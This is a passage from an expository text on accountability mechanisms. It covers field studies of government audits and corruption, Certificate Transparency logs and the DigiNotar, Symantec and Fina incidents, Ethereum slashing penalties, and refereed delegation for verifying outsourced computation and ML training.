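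Releasing a report before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by an estimated 3.6 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 5.3, so there is no clear overall effect. Ferraz and Finan had expected the effect to depend on what the report contained. Voters re-elected about 53 per cent of mayors whose pre-election reports showed no violations and about 20 per cent of those whose reports showed three. Among mayors whose reports came out after the election, the rate was close to 40 per cent at almost every level of corruption.

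These raw figures look more decisive than the statistical tests. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.1. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level and excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations. With all 373 municipalities included, the estimate is 3.8 points, with a standard error of 3.5.

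Voters seem to have judged each report against what they already believed. A mayor with one violation, about the typical number, lost little support, and a mayor with a clean report may have gained votes. If voters do judge reports this way, elections are a weak penalty for ordinary corruption, because a mayor who steals no more than people expect will lose few votes when the audit is published.

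The effect also depended on whether people heard about the report. Few Brazilians outside the largest cities read newspapers, but 27 per cent of the municipalities had a local AM radio station. In towns with one station, an early report of three violations reduced the chance of re-election by 16 points, compared with 4 points in towns with none. A clean report in a town with a station raised the chance by 17 points. Radio stations were not placed at random, so some other feature of these towns might explain the difference, but the pattern remained when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in income, education and population density.

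### Prosecutors or voters

Ferraz and Finan studied how voters punish past corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) examines whether the audits also prevented later corruption. The lottery had drawn some municipalities more than once, with 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015, so the paper compares places on their second audit with places on their first. Both groups had faced the same chance of being drawn, on average about 1.3 per cent in each lottery, and differed only in whether auditors had visited before.

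Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in municipalities that auditors had visited before. It also fell by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbouring municipality they had visited, but only in places with local media, where a mayor was likely to hear about a neighbour's audit. These reductions are modest, given that auditors found that about 30 per cent of the funds they examined had been diverted.

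A past audit could reduce corruption because voters remove bad mayors, because mayors fear being voted out, or because they fear other penalties, such as prison or disgrace. Avis and colleagues find that an audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 per cent. They also fitted a model of mayors' decisions to the data, in which 94 per cent of the reduction comes from fear of penalties other than losing an election. In the same model, increasing those penalties by 5 per cent would reduce corruption by about 20 per cent. Raising voters' chance of detecting corruption by 5 percentage points would reduce it by only 9 per cent among first-term mayors and 1 per cent among second-term mayors, who cannot stand again.

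The 94 per cent depends on the model's assumptions, and it does not separate legal punishment from damage to a mayor's reputation. Still, the earlier results make it plausible that elections did little to deter corruption. About 40 per cent of Brazil's mayors could not stand again in 2004, whatever their record. Of the eligible mayors with a clean early report, nearly half were not re-elected.

Unelected municipal staff seem to have responded less. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found only one short-run improvement among bureaucrats after an audit: management practices got better for four years, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this limited response surprising because Brazilian law allows severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats too.

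### Good behaviour before an expected audit

Puerto Rico's government has audited municipalities routinely since the 1950s and made the findings public, according to *Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009). The paper, an early version of their study, covers reports from 1987 to 2006. Puerto Rican mayors can anticipate an audit and prepare for it, whereas Brazilian mayors cannot know when the lottery will pick them.

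*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) compared municipalities whose audits were published before an election with those whose audits were published after it. Corruption was considerably lower where the audit came out before the election, and mayors there were more likely to be re-elected. But the next audit found no less corruption in those municipalities than in the others.

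Bobonis and his co-authors conclude that audits help voters choose politicians who are "responsive but corruptible". Such a mayor behaves well when voters are about to see his accounts but is willing to steal at other times. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2011) add that a mayor whose reputation has improved is likely to take more in the following term, because he can risk losing some goodwill. Voters are therefore mistaken to treat a good report as evidence of character, because it shows only how the mayor behaved when they were about to read it.

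The results from Brazil and Puerto Rico are compatible. In Brazil, officials always faced the risk of another audit, and the main deterrent seems to have been legal trouble, which does not depend on the electoral calendar. In Puerto Rico, the effect appeared just before elections and faded afterwards. This suggests that random timing would make the effect last longer, though the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure. Olken raises a related concern that villages audited regularly may learn over time how to bribe the auditors. He suggests rotating auditors, or auditing less often and punishing more severely.

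### Moving to what auditors do not check

Olken's auditors examined accounts and inspected roads but did not ask who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became 7.9 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road (standard error 3.4). The increase for relatives of the project head was 13.8 points (standard error 6.0). These effects are large, given that only 30 per cent of households in the survey had anyone working on the project for pay.

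Officials may have hired relatives as a favour to their families in place of stealing money, or because they wanted a better road and trusted their relatives to work hard. Olken tested the second explanation by looking at people with many social ties, whom an official might also trust. He found no significant increase in their employment, which he regards as suggestive evidence of nepotism but not proof.

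In Chile, officials who expected closer checks changed how they bought goods. Public bodies there can hold an auction or contract directly with a supplier, and procurement officers have some discretion over which to use. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) compared bodies just above and just below a cutoff in a score that influenced their chance of an audit. These bodies should be alike in other respects, so a jump in behaviour at the cutoff is probably due to the audits. This inference would fail if officials could manipulate their scores, but Gerardino and colleagues found no unusual cluster of public bodies on either side.

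Audits led officials to use fewer auctions. Competition among suppliers fell, and small firms, local firms and existing suppliers won more of the contracts. The auditors' procedure explains the shift away from auctions, because an auction involves more steps that they can check. Auctions received more than twice as many checks as similar direct contracts and produced twice as many detected infractions. In a 2023 draft, Gerardino and colleagues add that procurement officers regard the consequences of an infraction as severe.

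An honest officer has the same reason to avoid auctions. Suppose she makes a mistake in one step out of 50, and auditors check 50 steps of an auction but only 20 of a direct contract. She can expect one infraction from the auction and 0.4 from the contract. An auditor who only counts infractions will rate her more highly if she chooses the contract, even though she does her job no better and the procurement rules favour auctions. Counting infractions per check would remove this particular advantage.

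The Chilean result shows that a record can change which activities people choose as well as how honestly they carry them out, though it doesn't show that anyone stole more. Chilean officials avoided the procedure that auditors examined most closely, whereas the Wells Fargo managers neglected work their bank did not measure.

### Recording, publication and punishment

A government that audits its officials usually records their conduct, publishes the findings and threatens a penalty at the same time. How well a study can separate the effects of these depends on what differed between the groups it compared.

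| Study | What differed between the groups | What the groups had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Olken (audits) | Whether officials expected a certain audit and a public reading of its findings | A spending report by the village team |
| Ferraz and Finan | Whether the findings came out before the election | An audit, sooner or later |
| Avis and colleagues | Whether auditors had visited before | The chance of being drawn in the lottery |
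| Bobonis and colleagues | Whether the findings came out before the election | Routine public audits |
| Gerardino and colleagues | Whether the public body was likely to face an audit | The choice between auctions and direct contracts |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of being recorded. A great deal of money disappeared in the Javanese villages even though every village had to file a spending report, so nobody knows how much more would have disappeared without the reports. Records that officials did not write themselves clearly had some effect, but they always came with the prospect of exposure or punishment.

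The evidence for expected punishment is stronger. In Java, officials were already stealing less before auditors had reached most of the villages. Avis and colleagues describe another Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the government told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local procurement involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. But publication was part of the threat in both cases, and it may have been most of the threat in Java, where village officials caught stealing were rarely prosecuted and more often had to return the money in public.

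Audits can change behaviour without being published. Avis and colleagues also cite a Danish experiment by Kleven and others, in which taxpayers reported more income after an audit. Tax audits are ordinarily confidential, so the taxpayers were presumably responding to the tax authority rather than to their neighbours. But the Brazilian results on radio stations and neighbouring municipalities suggest that publication has an additional effect, by informing voters and warning other mayors. Those results are not experimental, because who heard about the audits was not randomly assigned in either case.

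Ferraz and Finan describe an experiment that would directly measure how publication affects voters. The government would audit every municipality and release the findings for a random selection. They consider this experiment unethical and politically unfeasible. To learn how publication affects mayors, the government would also have to tell each mayor in advance whether it would publish his report.

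## Public logs of web certificates

Government auditors review only part of the work of some officials. Browser makers have gone further with certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, by requiring each certificate to be recorded in a public log before browsers will accept it.

When someone types a bank's address into a browser, the browser has to check that the server answering belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a small file that links the bank's domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. A company called a certificate authority signed the file after checking that the requester controlled the domain. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system. The user is the principal and the authorities are the agents,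 although the browser maker chooses the agents.

Google's Ben Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that browsers trust several hundred authorities, any of which can vouch for any domain. The bank therefore gains little by choosing a careful authority, because an impostor can get a certificate from a careless one. An impostor who can also intercept a customer's traffic can pose as the bank.

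### The DigiNotar breach

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate from its servers. DigiNotar's staff found out on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that had stopped working. By the end of the month they had revoked (declared invalid) 332 certificates, according to figures in the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011). *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

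The staff had missed at least one certificate, for google.com, whose serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. In August an attacker used it to pose as Google to about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The attack was discovered only because Chrome, Google's browser, had a built-in list of acceptable certificates for Google's sites. On 28 August a user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a help forum.

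Only DigiNotar kept a record of the certificates it issued, and the intruder could edit that record. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers, and someone had tampered with the logs. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but warned that the list was incomplete, because a lack of suspicious entries in the logs did not rule out others. DigiNotar also ran a service that told browsers whether a certificate was still valid. Until investigators changed it on 1 September, the service answered "good" for any serial number that the company had no record of.

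The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, as did most browser makers that still trusted it, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Laurie writes that for a time the Dutch could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically, because government services relied on DigiNotar's certificates. The prospect of losing its whole business may also have given the company a reason to keep quiet in July.

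### How a certificate enters a log

Chrome's built-in list could not protect every site, since each owner would have to ask Google for an entry and ask again after losing a key. In November 2011 the Google engineer Adam Langley outlined an alternative on his blog, in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011). Authorities would enter certificates in public logs, browsers would check that they had done so, and domain owners would watch the logs. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, turned the idea into a protocol, which works as follows:

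1. The authority signs a draft of the certificate and sends it to one or more logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, but signing an improper draft counts as issuing an improper certificate.
2. The log's operator checks that the signatures lead back to a recognised authority, which keeps out spam and identifies who is responsible. The operator then returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period.
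3. The authority puts the timestamp into the final certificate, and the website's server sends it to each visiting browser.
4. The browser checks the signature on the timestamp and refuses a certificate that has none.
5. Before the period ends, the operator adds the certificate to the log and signs a new summary of the whole log.
6. Anyone can download the entries and look for certificates that should not exist.

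According to Laurie, he and his colleagues first wanted each certificate to carry proof that it was already in the log. But an operator keeps copies of a log in several places, and syncing them can take hours or even days when something fails. The authorities would not accept that delay, so the timestamp is only a promise that the certificate will be logged. This means a false certificate can work for a short time before anyone can see it in the log.

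An authority can still sign a certificate without logging it, but a browser that checks for log timestamps will reject it. This check deals with missing entries, which signatures and hashes alone could not do.

A log's timestamp does not mean that a certificate was properly issued. The log's operator cannot know whether Google asked for a certificate for google.com, so Google has to check the log for certificates it did not request.

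### Three hashes for one certificate

Readers need a way to check a log without downloading all of it or trusting its operator. Checking an old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash requires working through every entry in between. Laurie and colleagues instead used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs.

In a log of eight certificates, for example, the operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8, then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that H12 is the hash of H1 and H2. Two more rounds produce a single hash, the root. The operator signs the root along with the time and the number of entries.

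```
                    root
              /              \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Suppose a reader has certificate 3 and the signed root. To prove that the certificate is in the log, the operator sends the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The reader hashes certificate 3 to get H3 and combines it with H4 to get H34. Combining H12 with H34 gives H1234, and combining that with H5678 gives a root. If this matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. An operator who had left the certificate out would have to find other hashes that lead from it to the signed root, and a sound hash function makes that practically impossible.

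This inclusion proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. The proof contains about 20 hashes for a log of a million certificates and about 30 for a log of a billion, and even 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

A second kind of proof, which Laurie and colleagues call a consistency proof, shows that nobody has changed or removed old entries. Suppose the reader saved yesterday's root, when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now sends H1234, H56 and H78. The reader hashes the first two together and checks the result against yesterday's root. He then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678 to get today's root. Both roots depend on the same H1234 and H56, so the first six certificates have not changed. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 overnight, H1234 would be different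 and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

### Two versions of the same log

Both proofs start from a root, and neither shows whether other people have the same root. An operator working with an attacker could present a split view by keeping two trees. The victim's browser would receive roots from a tree that contains the false google.com certificate, and Google would receive roots from one that does not. Because the operator only appends to each tree, every proof within it would succeed, and Google would never see the certificate.

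Laurie and colleagues proposed that everyone who reads a log compare signed roots, a practice they call gossip. If no consistency proof can connect two roots, the operator has signed two conflicting histories and cannot deny it. Laurie suggested that browsers could exchange a few items with each website they visit, but the 2013 protocol left the method to a later document.

In witness co-signing, outside organisations called witnesses compare a log's roots before readers rely on them. Each witness remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the old root and the new one, and signs only if the proof succeeds. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. If the operator keeps two versions of the log, an honest witness that has signed a root from one version will not sign a conflicting root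 from the other, because no consistency proof connects them.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a log operator to get conflicting roots accepted. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting roots need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must sign both. If readers require only three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough, provided that the operator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the other two. However, under the four-signature rule, the log cannot produce acceptable roots whenever two witnesses are offline.

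The protection in use in 2026 is simpler. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs itself. To stay hidden from such a browser, an attacker therefore needs the help or the stolen keys of a certificate authority and two log operators. Witnesses would add little to this check on their own, because they sign roots and the browser checks only timestamps. A newer design, Merkle Tree Certificates, would fix this by putting an inclusion proof and the signatures of outside parties in each certificate, but it is still a draft.

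### Symantec's test certificates

Chrome began to require logging in January 2015, at first only for Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities also check the identity of the organisation. On 14 September 2015 an authority owned by Symantec, an American security company, signed a draft Extended Validation certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015).

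After an investigation, Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The certificates for unregistered domains could not have deceived visitors to any existing site, but they showed that Symantec was signing certificates without checking who controlled the domain.

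Google was the injured party in this case, but it also ran a log and made a browser, which it could use to punish Symantec. A private accusation from a company in that position would have deserved some suspicion. But Google sent its findings to the organisations that run other root stores, and those organisations could check the findings against the logs, one of which belonged to another company.

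Older forms of oversight had been less effective. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list kept by the maker of Firefox, dates the improper test certificates to April 2009. It also reports that Symantec's audits for 2015 noted several failings, including that unauthorised employees could issue certificates. Mozilla did not object when it received those audits, and later decided it could not reasonably punish Symantec for their contents alone.

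Google first imposed a limited penalty, requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 and to undergo a third-party security audit. Unlike removal from Chrome, this left Symantec with something to lose from further violations. It also improved the evidence for any later case.

That case began in January 2017, when the independent researcher Andrew Ayer (2017) reported in *Misissued/Suspicious Symantec Certificates* that he had found more improper certificates in the logs. Some listed the organisation as "test" and its location as "test, Korea". Symantec traced 127 of the suspicious certificates to CrossCert, a South Korean company. Symantec had given CrossCert access to its issuing system, as Böck (2017) explains in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. Browser users were thus relying on a company that their browser makers had never chosen.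 According to Mozilla's list, CrossCert and three other partners had been technically able to issue Extended Validation certificates without the required audits, and three of the four had done so.

In March 2017 Google proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec, and several browser makers agreed on a gradual schedule. Mozilla planned for Firefox to start rejecting Symantec certificates in May 2018 if they were issued before 1 June 2016, and to remove Symantec's authorities in October 2018, with some exceptions. The older certificates were presumably riskier, because Symantec had not been required to log all of them.

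Symantec's planned removal came three years after Google found the first draft certificate, whereas browser makers dropped DigiNotar within about a week of the forum post. A browser that rejects an authority also rejects every website that still uses its certificates, so browser makers delayed Symantec's removal to give its customers time to replace theirs.

### The unread certificates for 1.1.1.1

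Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into the numerical addresses computers use, and millions of devices rely on it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina entered them in the public logs, but the first public report, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, appeared only on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

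Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the wrong addresses by mistake. Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina had revoked nine of them before September, five within 33 minutes of their becoming valid, but kept issuing more. Another remained valid for over three months. Fina also said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

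Cloudflare had every reason to be watching. Besides operating logs, it offers its customers a service that alerts them to new certificates for their domains. It gives three explanations for its own failure:

- Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not built good enough filters, and it manages so many names that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand.
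- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Staff then misfiled two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September. A third message, sent to a public mailing list, reached the right team, and Cloudflare then took about an hour and a half to compile a first list of nine certificates. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them within 20 hours of the mailing-list message.

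Cloudflare also says it was lucky to find them. The root stores of Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not include Fina by default, but Microsoft's did. Unlike browsers, most programs that send encrypted queries to 1.1.1.1 don't check for timestamps, so the certificates would still have worked with any of those programs that trusted Fina, even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

Logging and monitoring are therefore separate tasks, and deterrence depends on both. The probability of punishing a guilty authority, q1, is the product of three probabilities: that its false certificate reaches a log, that someone then reads the entry and recognises the problem, and that a browser maker acts on the complaint. If every false certificate reaches a log, someone recognises one in ten, and browser makers act on half of the complaints, q1 is only 0.05. The penalty then has to be 20 times the gain,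 even if innocent authorities are never punished. Having more people read the logs would raise q1 in a way that better cryptography would not, but nobody has a duty to read them. The system relies on domain owners checking the logs for their own domains and on researchers such as Ayer, whereas some blockchains pay people to find false claims.

Fina's certificates look like carelessness rather than calculated fraud, so the case is weak evidence of how a dishonest authority would behave. It does show how unlikely it can be that anyone reads a log entry in time, even for an address as well known as 1.1.1.1 and an owner as well equipped as Cloudflare. Smaller site owners are unlikely to do better unless someone else watches the logs for them. There are also more entries to check as authorities move to shorter-lived certificates, because owners have to renew them more often and each renewal adds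 an entry.

An unread entry still has some value, because the log preserves it. Cloudflare could reconstruct 18 months of Fina's conduct in a few hours, including certificates that had already expired or that Fina had revoked. An authority considering misconduct has to allow for the possibility that someone will read the log years later. But a late discovery would not have helped anyone whose queries an attacker had already intercepted.

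## Blockchain deposits and disputes over outsourced computation

Browser makers spent months deciding how to punish Symantec, whereas Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, automatically takes money from some offenders once the evidence enters the ledger. That evidence is enough to prove the offence, so nobody has to judge the case. Other misconduct, such as giving a false answer to a long calculation, is discovered only if somebody does the work of checking, and that person needs a reason to do it.

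### Two signatures as proof

Ethereum is a hash chain whose entries, called blocks, contain batches of transactions. An operator locks up a deposit of at least 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to become a validator and help maintain the chain. Validators take turns proposing new blocks and cast signed votes on which blocks belong in the chain. A dishonest validator could vote for two conflicting histories, one in which it has paid a seller and one in which it still has the money, much as a dishonest log operator could keep two trees.

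Ethereum punishes this by slashing, the automatic forfeiture of part or all of the deposit. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Ben Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, lists the offences. A validator must not:

- propose two different blocks for the same place in the chain
- cast two different votes in the same round of voting
- cast one vote that spans another, such as a vote linking checkpoints 2 and 5 and a vote linking checkpoints 3 and 4 (checkpoints are the blocks at which validators make the earlier history final)

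Each offence leaves two signed messages that contradict each other. Anyone who has both can report them, and every computer in the network can check the signatures. Nobody needs to know which message was right or what the operator intended. A validator that never signs contradictory messages won't be punished unless someone steals its key, so q0, the chance of punishing an innocent agent, is close to zero for a careful operator.

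### What an offender loses

The amounts in force in 2026 come from Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for an upgrade made in 2025. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, still had no date for the live network in late November, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). An offender loses money in three ways:

1. It immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, which is 0.0078 ETH on a deposit of 32.
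2. It has to leave, but cannot withdraw its money for about 36 days. Throughout that time it pays the usual charge for missing votes, which comes to about 0.05 ETH according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*, a guide from a company that runs validators.
3. After 18 days it pays a further penalty that depends on how many others offended at about the same time.

If B is the offender's balance, S the total balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its offence, and T the total balance of all active validators, the further penalty is:

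B × 3S/T, up to a maximum of B

The table assumes that validators have deposited 40 million ETH in all.

| Total slashed in the same period | Further penalty on a 32 ETH deposit |
|---|---|
| 32 ETH (one validator) | 0.00008 ETH |
| 1,280 ETH (40 validators) | 0.003 ETH |
| 400,000 ETH (1 per cent) | 0.96 ETH |
| 4 million ETH (10 per cent) | 9.6 ETH |
| 13.3 million ETH or more (a third) | 32 ETH |

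The multiplier is 3 because a successful attack requires validators with at least a third of the total deposit to vote twice. Making a history final takes votes from two thirds of the deposit, so two conflicting final histories need four thirds between them, and at least a third must have voted for both. At that level each offender loses its entire deposit, and the attack costs at least 13.3 million ETH. A single double vote does almost no harm to the chain and costs the offender about 0.06 ETH. This is marginal deterrence, in which penalties rise with the harm, but it relies on the number of offenders as a sign of danger. If a fault in widely used software made thousands of honest validators sign twice in the same week, which could happen, they would face the same penalties as attackers.

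The immediate fine used to be 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH on a deposit of 32 ETH. Electra also raised the maximum balance that counts for one validator from 32 ETH to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a validator with the new maximum would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. The new fine equals the reward for reporting an offence, so an operator with two validators could report one of them in a block the other proposes and recover the whole fine. The operator would then lose only the penalties for missed votes and any further penalty.

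### Slashings so far

Almost all known offenders seem to have been careless. eth2book attributes every slashing it could trace, with one exception, to operators who ran the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps to have a backup in case one failed. When both machines are working, they can sign conflicting votes. The exception was a proposer attacking a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to proposers.

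A larger case followed on 10 September 2025. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* links most of the validators to Ankr, a company that runs them for customers. Unlock Blockchain, another news site, counted 39 and blamed human error. According to CryptoSlate, one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300. That is far more than the immediate fine on 32 ETH. It would match the fine on a balance of about 1,230 ETH, so either the validator was unusually large or the figure includes other losses.

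These cases provide little evidence about whether slashing deters fraud. Nobody has had to pay the penalty for a mass attack, but that could be because the penalty works or because nobody wanted to attack. The relay case suggests that the smaller penalty may be too low. Someone who can cheat another party without threatening the whole chain needs to gain only a little more than 0.06 ETH to profit from a double signature.

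### Silence and missing data

A validator that signs nothing leaves no evidence of misconduct. If its vote is missing from the ledger, it may have refused to vote, its internet connection may have failed, or the proposers may have left its vote out. Auer, Monnet and Shin (2021) point out in *Distributed ledgers and the governance of money* that there is no technical way to force a validator to sign. Ethereum imposes a penalty for a missing vote whatever the cause, and normally keeps it low. A validator that misses votes for 36 days loses 0.05 ETH, less than 0.2 per cent of a 32 ETH deposit. A large penalty would fall on every honest operator with a power cut. The penalty rises steeply only when so many validators are absent that the chain can no longer finalise blocks.

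Withheld data causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a company publishes the hash of a batch of transactions but not the batch itself. A customer complains, and a minute later the company releases the data. Anyone who checks afterwards will find the data and cannot tell whether the company was late or the customer lied. Rewarding complaints would encourage false ones, while fining people for complaints that appear false would punish honest customers.

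### Paying the keepers of the ledger

Slashing also depends on the validators, since the evidence has no effect until one of them puts it in a block. In Auer and colleagues' model of such record keepers, checking transactions takes effort and a keeper may accept a bribe to falsify an entry, so keepers have to earn more than their costs to be reliable. Like Becker and Stigler's officials, they behave well because they would otherwise lose that premium.

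If the ledger's keepers care enough about future income, one well-paid keeper is best. Otherwise, keeping a single keeper honest is too expensive, and the best design has several keepers and smaller transactions, so that there is less to gain from a bribe. Having several keepers is therefore a costly way to make up for weak incentives. The model also implies that when there is more than one keeper, they must trade on the ledger themselves, because otherwise they would not suffer if it stopped working.

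Ethereum's reward for reporting an offence goes to the proposer of the block that contains the evidence. The software has a provision for paying whoever found the offence, but Ethereum does not use it, because a proposer could copy the report and claim the discovery. eth2book notes that enough volunteers have so far searched for double votes without pay, and only one is needed. Volunteers may be harder to find when the checking takes more work.

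### Checking by replay

A valid signature does not show that an answer is correct, so most disputes about a calculation require someone to examine the work. PeerReview, a system that Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, does this by replaying the computation. Each computer in a network keeps a hash chain of the messages it receives and sends, and gives signed hashes from the chain to the computers it communicates with. Other computers, called witnesses, run the logged inputs through their own copy of the program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the log is proof of a fault. A computer that does not hand over its log is only suspected of a fault, because the request may not have arrived.

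The recipients of the messages act as second writers, since they hold evidence of what the computer sent them. But a witness has to repeat the whole computation, which doesn't help someone who outsourced it because it was too big for their own machine.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) removed most of that burden with a method called refereed delegation. The client gives the same program and input to several servers. If they all return the same answer, the client accepts it. If two of them disagree, a referee, who may be the client, finds a single step on which they disagree and runs only that step.

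Suppose the program has 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. The servers agree on the starting state (the contents of the machine's memory and registers) but disagree on the final one. The referee asks each server for a hash of the state halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement arose in the second half; otherwise, it arose in the first. The referee then halves the remaining stretch in the same way. The table shows this process for a server that makes its first mistake at step 700,000.

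| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | same | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | different | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | same | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | different | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | | | |
| 20 | 699,999 | same | 699,999 to 700,000 |

After 20 rounds, the servers agree on the state before step 700,000 and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step to see which server was wrong. If the servers compute their hashes with a Merkle tree, the referee doesn't need the full state, because one server can send the few pieces of memory the step uses, along with inclusion proofs. Doubling the program's length adds only one round. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and found it practical on commercial cloud services.

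One honest server is enough to guarantee the right answer. All its states are correct, so in any dispute with another server, the last state they both accept is also correct. At the next step, the referee's result will match the honest server's. The honest server therefore beats every server that returns a wrong answer, however many there are, whereas a majority vote would fail if more than half the servers colluded. If every server is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer, though he can still expose the servers whose answers differ from the winner's. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and he exposes none of them.

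### From cloud servers to rollups

Long calculations on Ethereum are very expensive because all its computers repeat one another's work. Refereed delegation offers a way around this, and according to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), it became the foundation for Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism. Truebit is a design for outsourcing calculations from a blockchain. Arbitrum and Optimism are optimistic rollups, which process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. When *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) surveyed them, Arbitrum had about 65 per cent of the market and Optimism about 19 per cent.

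A rollup's operator posts a result and a deposit, and the result stands unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. Users can't withdraw their money until that period ends. If someone challenges the result, a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules) settles the dispute, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

A losing party would rather stop answering than reach the final step, so the contract also has to deal with silence. In the dispute game that *Hollow Victory* (2025) models, a party loses if it misses a deadline. This works better than complaining about missing data, because the ledger shows whose turn it was and whether an answer arrived in time. But an honest party can lose this way if validators refuse to include its answers. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), a rollup's security therefore requires at least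 one honest challenger to be watching at all times and the main chain to accept its messages. Ethereum's developers have planned a feature that would make it harder to exclude valid transactions, but The Block reports that in November 2026 some of them proposed dropping it to work on protection against quantum computers.

### Training runs that match exactly

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to machine learning. Their protocol, Verde, lets a client hire several companies to train or run a model and settle any disagreement among them without a powerful computer. The alternative with the strongest guarantee is a cryptographic proof that the company ran the right program, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving a single training step of a model with only 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

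Verde searches in two stages. The companies save checkpoints during training, and the referee compares the checkpoints' hashes to find the stretch where they first differ. The companies rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints until only one training step is left. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1 per cent but need terabytes of storage for a model with eight billion parameters. The referee then finds the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, where the companies differ. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power that the model needs. The referee can sometimes avoid running it, for example when the hashes show that a company used the wrong operation or started from the wrong weights.

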